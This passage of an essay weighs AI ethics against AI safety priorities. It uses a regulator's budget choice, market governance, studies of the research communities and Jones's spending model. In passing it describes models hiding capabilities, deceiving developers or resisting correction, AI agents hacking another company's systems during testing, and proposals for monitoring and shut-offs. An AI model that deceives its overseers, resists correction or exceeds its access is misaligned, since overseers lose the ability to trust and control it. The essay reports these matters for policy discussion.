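# The debate over short-term and long-term AI risk, and whether market governance can bridge it

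## What divides the two sides, and what market governance is

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence have long disagreed about which should come first. Some work mainly on present harms, the damage deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, and loss of privacy and jobs. Others work mainly on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control or a permanent tyranny. The first kind of work is usually called AI ethics and the second AI safety, and commentators tend to describe the dispute as one between short-term and long-term risk.

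A regulator with the time and budget for only one AI programme this year would have to choose between the two sides. Some of her staff want to investigate software that ranks job applicants, because it marks down qualified people from certain groups. Others want to build tests for loss of control, which would show whether the most capable models hide what they can do or resist correction by their developers. An adviser notes that both kinds of system come out of the same market and proposes working on that market instead, including who competes in it, what firms must disclose and who pays for damage. If the adviser is right, one programme would reduce both kinds of danger, and the staff would not need to settle their argument. This is the bridging claim. Judging it requires knowing what the staff disagree about, which the labels "short-term" and "long-term" describe poorly.

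### Two communities and two letters

AI safety and AI ethics began with different concerns. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to the worry that researchers were approaching a level of capability they could not control, which could lead to human extinction. Its researchers therefore forecast what future systems will be able to do and study value alignment, the problem of making a machine's programmed objective match what people want. Research on fairness in machine learning, a large part of what became AI ethics, started among data-mining researchers who noticed that data-driven systems could be biased. The news organisation ProPublica spurred this research when it reported racial inequalities in software used for pretrial detention decisions. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency then grew into a conference, FAccT,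 which remains one of the main venues for AI ethics.

The two sides also drew their people and money from different places. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an AI safety community has formed since the early 2000s around effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with the resources available), longtermism (loosely, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today) and the study of threats to human existence. Its members recruit newcomers through web forums, career advice and prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave a great deal of money to such causes through a fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued. AI ethics has roots in critical theory and in science and technology studies, whose practitioners look for the social causes of technical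 failures.

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, joked that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other" like the rival Judean fronts in the Monty Python film. Häggström (2024) retells the joke in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He thinks it exaggerates the hostility, but wishes it were further from the truth.

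Two public statements in 2023 turned the tension between the two sides into an open dispute. The Future of Life Institute published the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March, as an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories described AI labs as caught in an "out-of-control race". They asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. They also called for outside audits, certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, among other measures. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, its authors objected on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) that the letter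 drew attention away from harms already under way.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May. It presented a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, mentioned malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks to address. This did not satisfy the critics. Nature's editors objected in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that talk of extinction benefits technology firms. Price and Connelly disputed the editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023).

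Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side, though he had expected them from both. He places himself nearer to AI safety and may hear one side's complaints more easily than the other's. The calls rest on a belief that AI safety takes attention and money away from present harms. Häggström notes that the total need not be fixed, since alarm about one danger of AI may raise interest in all of them, and he cites two preliminary studies that support this. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, and an experiment by Friedrich found that people who had first met AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. Neither study is conclusive, and the regulator's own budget is fixed in any case.

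### What "short-term" and "long-term" run together

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the popular picture of two opposed camps is a caricature. In that picture, one camp cares about social harms, thinks their causes are social and regards recent excitement about AI as hype, while the other cares about extinction, thinks the problem is technical and thinks the excitement is justified. Bristow and colleagues also object to nearly all the terms used in the debate. "Short-term" is a bad name for bias and inequality because they will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can make people who work on them sound short-sighted. "Safety" misleads if it covers only extinction, because biased police software is also a safety issue for the people it singles out. "Ethics" applies to both sides, since a duty to future generations is an ethical idea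 too.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already gone through the definitions then in use and found four different things packed into them:

- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society come now or much later.
- **Capabilities:** whether the systems that cause them exist today or would have to be much more advanced.
- **Certainty:** how well anyone understands the problem, as against how far it rests on speculation.
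- **Extremity:** how large the effects might be.

Short-term and long-term are matters of degree, and some writers have defined the two ends of the scale by different measures. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage called an issue near-term if society was already grappling with it, and long-term if it would arise, or become much worse, only with far more advanced AI, so an issue could be both.

Three examples show that the dimensions can vary independently. The placements are rough, and anyone who thinks loss of control is impossible would fill in the last row differently.

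| Example | When the impact comes | Capability of the systems | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Now | Existing | High; researchers can measure it | Serious for the applicants, far short of a threat to humanity |
| Gradual loss of privacy, as data-hungry AI changes what people accept | Builds over decades | Existing | Moderate; the trend is visible, the end point is not | Wide, and perhaps hard to reverse |
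| Loss of control over a highly capable AI | Within years, in the view of many who fear it | Beyond today's | Low, and in sharp dispute | Up to human extinction |

Hiring software fits the short-term label by every criterion. The privacy example, which Prunkl and Whittlestone raise, involves short-term technology but has long-term consequences. They feared that such mixed problems would go unstudied because neither camp would see them as its own.

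The label "long-term" has become most outdated for loss of control. In 2020 this risk sat at the far end of all four scales. Ajeya Cotra, in the most respected forecast of that time, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By the middle of 2024, Häggström reports, many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years, and leading experts spoke of a decisive breakthrough before the end of the decade. He therefore proposed dropping "long-term". At the end of 2026, the end of the decade is three or four years away, less time than many governments need to write a law and bring it into force. A person who expects catastrophe by then differs from the critics about how probable and how bad it is, rather than when it would happen.

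When people muddle the dimensions, they end up refuting positions their opponents do not hold. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was arguing against, had not assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really differed over how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now, which a survey of dates could not have settled.

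The regulator's two groups of staff disagree partly about facts. Bristow and colleagues put the probability of uncontrollable AI agents near the root of the dispute. People in AI safety generally think such agents will become possible if development continues, while people in AI ethics tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. But two officials who agreed on that probability could still want to spend the money differently. One may hold that help should go first to those who already bear the heaviest burdens, and the other that every life counts equally, including lives not yet begun. Testing a model can't settle that disagreement. The two groups also disagree about whether advanced AI is feasible. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng once expressed doubt about this by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

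The debate also includes groups outside these two camps. Bristow and colleagues list accelerationists, who want development to go faster, along with security specialists, open-source developers, investors and people in the poorer countries where most of humanity lives. Many of them share some beliefs with each camp and reject others.

### How separate the communities are

Two studies of the research literature show that the division is more than a matter of words, though smaller than its reputation suggests. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They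 classed a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. The two pure groups each made up about 45 per cent of the papers, and mixed papers made up 9.5 per cent.

Researchers strongly prefer to collaborate with their own side. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same community. The pure safety group had 1,233 such authors and the pure ethics group 1,003, so if they had chosen partners at random, only about half of the collaborations would have been within a group.

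The 83.1 per cent figure describes a preference among specialists, however. It seems to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of those with two or more papers in the same data. Roytburg and Miller give separate rates of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. For every collaboration between the two fields, those rates imply about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9 collaborations, or 83 per cent, are within a field. This matches the headline figure only if mixed authors are not counted as a third group. Mixed authors do not necessarily connect the two fields, since a single paper with keywords from both lists is enough to classify someone as mixed. Still, if half the regular contributors touch both subjects, the field is less divided than the headline figure suggests.

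Another prominent result of the study is weak. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors are on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities, and they conclude that contact depends on a handful of brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore reflects the hubs found in co-authorship networks, rather than the division between safety and ethics. Their measure of distance is more informative. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled, a real but modest gap. The sample also leaves out preprints, where much new safety research first appears, and co-authorship data do not show who reads whose work.

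Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, most of which they gathered from the websites of labs and individual researchers. Some topics appeared almost wholly in one field. Only the ethics papers dealt much with the management of workers by algorithm or with people who cannot appeal against automated decisions, while agents that improve themselves or collude with one another received much attention only in the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and inadequate governance. The fields still approach some of these risks differently. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable and accountable for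 a system, while safety researchers more often ask whether it stays reliable throughout its life.

The wording of the two literatures has also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more similar. Even allowing for this, the two communities overlap more in the problems they study than in the people who study them. One of those shared problems is governance, where the regulator's adviser wants to begin.

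### Market governance and its three forms

Market governance means steering firms by changing the structure of their market or their financial incentives, rather than by telling engineers directly how a system must behave. Market structure means how many firms compete at each layer of an industry, how large they are, who owns whom and how hard it is for newcomers to enter. In AI, the layers run from chips and data centres, through models, to the products that other companies build on those models. A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models, may sell access to a small vendor that turns a general model into hiring software, so both halves of the regulator's dilemma can come from one supply chain.

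The usual reason for interfering with a market is an externality, a cost that a firm imposes on others without bearing it itself. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning sells more drinks but does not bear the cost of its neighbours' lost sleep. Similarly, a vendor whose software wrongly rejects an applicant may lose nothing, because the applicant is not its customer. In the published version of their study, Roytburg and Miller warn that market forces may lead firms to treat alignment as this kind of externality.

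Competition can make the problem worse through race dynamics, in which rivals are under pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because being first brings an advantage. Suppose two newspapers have the same scandal. Each editor would like another day to check the facts but knows the other may print tonight, so both print the story unchecked. Neither editor is reckless, and replacing one with someone more careful would change little because the other paper would still print.

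The editors could solve their problem by calling each other and both promising to wait, but that promise might violate antitrust law. This law, known outside the United States as competition law, forbids monopolisation and agreements between competitors that restrain trade. In a standard case, it stops the only two bakeries in a town from agreeing on the price of a loaf, which would leave customers with nowhere else to go. It is less clear whether the law would also stop the editors, whose agreement might serve their readers. Competitors who are unsure may ask for an antitrust waiver, a government's permission to make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid.

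With these terms in hand, the adviser's proposal turns out to be three proposals, which work by different means.

The government can change which companies compete by blocking a merger, breaking up a dominant company, or making the owner of scarce computing power serve newcomers on fair terms. For hiring software, the hope is that employers who dislike a biased product can buy another. More competition could either raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI, because having more frontier labs would put more companies in the race to develop advanced AI but leave less power with any one of them.

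A government can change what firms pay for or must reveal without changing how many firms compete. Liability law makes a firm pay for damage it has caused, while compulsory insurance makes it pay a premium beforehand that should rise with the risk. Disclosure rules and independent audits give buyers, investors and courts information they can act on. Public procurement is another tool, since a ministry that refuses to buy untested hiring software gives vendors a reason to test it.

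**Letting competitors coordinate.** Frontier labs might agree on common safety tests, or on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. This is a larger version of the editors' telephone call, and it is the form of market governance for which labs might want an antitrust waiver. Such an agreement would do little about biased hiring software unless it covered those products too.

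The regulator cannot simply order all three. Breaking up a large lab adds a party to any agreement on pacing and makes the agreement harder to police. A waiver, in turn, lets firms cooperate when the break-up was supposed to make them compete harder. Audits, liability and disclosure are easier to combine with either policy, and people on both sides of the debate asked for them in 2023. The signatories of the pause letter wanted audits and liability. Their critics at DAIR, who blamed the race on "the profit motive", wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' outputs.

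## The case for putting present harms first

The staff who want to investigate hiring software start with the people it may already have turned away. Critics of the focus on extinction give four arguments for putting present harms first: these harms are certain and have identifiable victims; attention and money are scarce; talk of extinction benefits the companies that engage in it; and the causes of harm lie in corporate power, whatever the nature of machine intelligence. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and some who make them agree that AI carries serious long-term risks.

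### Harms with identifiable victims

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter in a statement that DAIR published in March 2023. They accused the letter of ignoring harms including the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data for profit and a flood of synthetic media. They also said that the people with a say in AI policy should include migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

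Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company Workday for discrimination after he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and none hired him. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let his age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday had told the court that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In her order, Lin did not find that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does, but at that scale a flaw in one vendor's product could affect a very large number of applicants.

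In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million. Replika is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. The authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' personal data and, at the time of the investigation, had no way to check whether a user was a child.

"Certain" is a strong word for some of these harms. Mobley first sued in February 2023, and more than two years later the court was still deciding who could join him and had not ruled on whether the software was biased. These harms are distinctive because someone can investigate them by interviewing applicants, demanding records and questioning a defendant.

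That advantage doesn't settle which harm should come first, because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a sure but smaller one. Under the safety rule Price and Connelly state, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because an unnecessary blood test does far less harm than sending home someone with a failing heart. For a technology that might threaten the human species, Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. They find it absurd to suggest that anyone, least of all Nature's editors, has shown the danger from AI to be that small.

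*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, criticizes the expected-value calculations that often accompany this kind of reply. These calculations multiply the value of each of an action's possible outcomes by its probability, add the results, and favor the action with the highest total. Suppose that investigating hiring software would certainly spare 10,000 people a wrongful rejection, while tests for loss of control would lower the chance of an event that kills all eight billion people by one in a million. The tests would then save 8,000 lives in expectation and would easily be the better choice. If they lowered the chance by only one in a billion, they would save eight lives in expectation, and there would be a good case for the hiring investigation.

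Nobody knows which figure is right. An insurer can price a car policy from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of a future one. Forecasters offer personal judgments that differ by orders of magnitude. The regulator's decision would therefore depend on which forecaster she listened to, and the critics regard that choice as political. Loi and colleagues add that the method favours harms it can quantify, because it assigns an immense number to extinction and none to the loss of dignity or of the right to contest a decision. They also describe a slower route to collapse, in which rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a takeover by misaligned AI and say longtermists give it far less attention,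 though they admit that establishing bias would require empirical research.

These objections seriously weaken precise-looking estimates, most of all those that count trillions of people not yet born. They weaken Price and Connelly's case less, because it depends only on the eight billion people now alive. An official who declines to put a number on a risk, and then gives it no money, has also made a political choice by treating the risk as small enough to ignore.

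### Scarce money and attention

The June 2023 editorial in Nature is the best-known statement of the worry that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter had argued much the same a month earlier in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* (2023). They called the focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today, and cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

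Loi and colleagues try to show where the money and influence went. They report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded also placed an adviser, Max Katz, in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but it does not show that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result. Nor does it show that the $336 million would otherwise have paid for work on biased software, since a donor who wants to prevent extinction may have no interest in hiring practices.

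The regulator's fixed budget does force a choice, and Loi and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of work can easily share it. They grant that each could in theory inform the other, but argue that someone who treats extinction as an almost infinite loss will rank it above every present harm, however severe, so the sharing would always favor work on extinction. This is a fair description of a strict longtermist, but not of everyone who fears catastrophe. Price and Connelly wanted both kinds of risk addressed, and mocked the idea that people can't worry about two things at once.

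### Who gains from talk of extinction

Nature's editors argued that talk of extinction benefits technology firms because the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for the technology, which brings investment and weakens the case for regulation. They said it also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. Loi and colleagues make a similar argument based on profit. Companies lose nothing if a future superintelligence stays under control, and if it does not, profits no longer matter to anyone. Worrying about it costs a company little today, whereas liability for a discriminatory product would cost money this year.

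Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, applied the argument to that September's news. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. Barrett called this a "misdirection play" that obscured the companies' reluctance to regulate themselves. They ask for national or even global rules, which are hard to obtain, when they could impose stricter tests on their own models at once. If Amodei believes that capabilities must grow more slowly, Barrett wrote, Anthropic should slow its own work. (Other critics say that a joint slowdown would protect the leading firms from newcomers.)

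A claim is not false just because the speaker stands to gain from it. Some of the people giving the warning have also quit their jobs at AI companies, and marketing is a poor explanation for that. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

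A company's failure to slow down unilaterally also doesn't prove that its leaders are insincere. Like the newspaper editor who waits, a lab that pauses alone may only hand its lead to a rival. Barrett has a stronger case on measures that would barely slow a lab down, such as keeping experimental models from breaking into other companies' servers.

A speaker's motive matters most when their word is the only evidence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) recounts how Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. When Hinton told a BBC interviewer that the figure was not unreasonable, her only answer was "Wow." Nobody can check such a number, so it is fair to ask who produced it and what they stand to gain. In the same article, Emily Bender complains that reporters treat people in the industry as authorities,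 whether they predict great benefits or disaster, and label everyone else a sceptic. The source matters much less when outsiders can check an argument or investigate a security breach.

Interests can also bias risk estimates downwards. Price and Connelly recall that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. People who want to launch something usually have reason to play down its dangers, so anyone who discounts AI executives' warnings should also discount their reassurances.

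### Corporate power as the cause

The DAIR reply rejects the idea that society must adapt to a technological future that a few companies have already decided. It argues that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. AlgorithmWatch has a related objection to organising policy around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, including those from highly capable models. But they argue that once people assume AGI is coming, they treat its arrival as a fixed condition on every other decision, when they should treat it as one outcome that governments may promote or prevent.

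The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, develops this argument in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta benefit from the belief that bigger models are better, because they own the computing power and data that such models need. Their apparent challengers also depend on large technology companies, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Employers, banks and police then use the resulting systems on people who often cannot refuse them or appeal. The institute therefore thinks we should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

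This criticism also applies to some of the regulator's ethics staff. In the report's road map for action, the AI Now Institute complains that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern either extinction or bias in a narrow technical sense, and that both are often remote from people's material lives. A tool that ranked applicants of every group equally well would still leave them with no say over its use. The institute would rather fight over data centres that raise local energy bills, or over firms that use intimate data to set individual prices and wages. Its remedies rely on worker organising, local campaigns, regulation and antitrust cases.

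Parts of *Artificial Power* have dated quickly. The institute wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses, current or foreseeable, and it treated coding assistants mainly as a way to undercut programmers' skills. Such tools have since changed how programmers work. But the institute had already written that its case holds whether or not the technology works well, and it is right, because a tool that works can concentrate power faster than one that fails.

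It is harder to say whether corporate power explains the risk of losing control. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system obey, a charity or a ministry that built one would face the same difficulty as a company. But commercial pressure may explain why someone would build it before solving that problem. Corporate power may therefore be a cause that present harms and catastrophic risk share. That is a reason to work on the market, as the regulator's adviser proposes, but it does not settle which harm to spend money on first.

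### AI as a normal technology

Many of these critics doubt that AI will become dangerously powerful soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain the reasons for that doubt most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

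Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps that people often merge: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations rearrange their work around those products. A breakthrough can speed up the first step without speeding up the others. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly in high-stakes uses, because mistakes there do serious harm and each sector has to learn from its own.

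Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the theory to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but argue that a capable system would cause disaster only if it acquired power and then used it against people. Much safety research tries to prevent the second step by giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep systems from gaining much power, through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would go back for redesign long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

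"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. No further research is needed to show that inequality, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power are real risks, so they matter far more if AI is normal technology. But the comparison also supports research into misalignment, because tests of whether a model deceives its developers could help resolve that question as measurements did for the asteroid.

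Some of the essay's forecasts have been more accurate than others. It predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because human performance in such tasks is already close to the limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong test of persuasion in general. Members of the public rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times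 as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The forecast still holds as worded, because changing one's mind about a policy harms nobody's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had remarked in advance that people often give to charity willingly. But the reasoning behind it looks much weaker. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had since trained against it disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, but speed seems to have made the difference in written persuasion, and nobody slows the AI down outside an experiment.

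Their description of programming also looks dated. In 2025 they judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest. The following July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and that his audience had faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did.

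The claim about slow adoption is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts much faster change and cites Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, as evidence. The company released an untested update, Grok declared itself "MechaHitler", and the company briefly withdrew it. Millions of people then went back to asking it for facts. The release was careless, but Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted caution only for high-consequence tasks, and a hospital may still be more cautious than a social network.

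Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, after a system has proved itself in less critical work. An incident in July 2026 poses a more serious difficulty for this view. AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. Barrett describes models of this kind as experimental, and these agents did their damage while still being tested, before they had proved themselves in less critical work.

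Narayanan and Kapoor have both defended and revised their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that one model's release was no reason to adopt their view. By the same reasoning, one impressive release would not refute it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They grant that AI has made rapid progress on research tasks with checkable answers, but in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the leading agents wrote.

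Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very fast progress, but in a joint essay in Asterisk magazine, both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and more cheaply. They differ over how soon that might happen and how much it would change. The case for putting present harms first therefore rests partly on a forecast that adoption will take decades. If it takes only a few years, institutions will have much less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

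Their advice to governments allows for the possibility that their forecast is wrong. They doubt that regulators can find a compromise between the two forecasts, because some policies reduce one danger and worsen the other. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies might contain a superintelligence, but it would also create the concentration of power they fear. Releasing open models widely would spread that power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit damage, and defend it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) against calls to restrict what companies may release. Several of their proposals would be useful whichever forecast proves right, including transparency from developers, mandatory reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

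## The case for putting catastrophe first

The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend helps a society that can recover from a shock. The regulator's other staff, who want tests for loss of control, worry about a shock that would make recovery impossible. They argue that the loss would be vast and permanent, that few people work on preventing it given its size, and that society could not learn to avoid it by trial and error.

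### Why a first failure might be the last

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes wide disagreement about this risk. Some experts find it plausible that humans could lose control of AI and die out. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it would notice and stop it in time.

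Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and nobody could reverse it. A catastrophe that left most people alive might also be permanent. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a small group that took power with AI's help would probably use AI to keep it. Some present harms are irreversible for the people who suffer them, but everyone else can still sue the company, change the product or vote for a stricter law.

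People usually make a dangerous technology safer by studying its accidents. After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and engineers redesign the part that failed. This only works if someone is left to investigate. Even Narayanan and Kapoor grant in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk adopting rules that do not work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait for proof.

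Whether few people work on the problem depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people trying to prevent an AI-enabled concentration of power, which is one danger among several. AI safety as a whole is no longer tiny, since Roytburg and Miller found about as many pure safety papers as pure ethics papers. Anyone who says the whole field is neglected therefore has to argue that the effort is small relative to the stakes, which requires some way of measuring the stakes.

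### Counting only people now alive

One argument for putting catastrophe first rests on the number of people who might ever live. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), stress that trillions of people may be born if humanity survives. A one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction would save eight lives in expectation if only people alive today counted, but about 1,000 if a trillion future people counted too. Nearly all of those 1,000 do not yet exist, so anyone who thinks we owe little to people who may never be born can reject the argument.

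In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) leaves future people out of his main calculation. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value a life, a figure that reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. By the same reasoning, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person.

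That is more than annual US economic output per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so people could spread it out. Jones reckons that 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate if the danger will come within the next 10 to 20 years.

This would be the price of removing the whole risk, which nobody can offer. Jones therefore builds a model in which money buys only partial protection. People divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, and then face the danger once. They should keep adding to safety until the last dollar of consumption they give up is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival it buys. At that point:

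*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, which Jones puts at about 180 times a year's consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If *η* is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right-hand side comes to 1.8 per cent, so people should spend a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

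In his full baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, about $13,400 for each American. This would reduce the risk only to 0.67 per cent after ten years. People would pay so much for a third of a percentage point because they value their lives far more than a few years of extra consumption.

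| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
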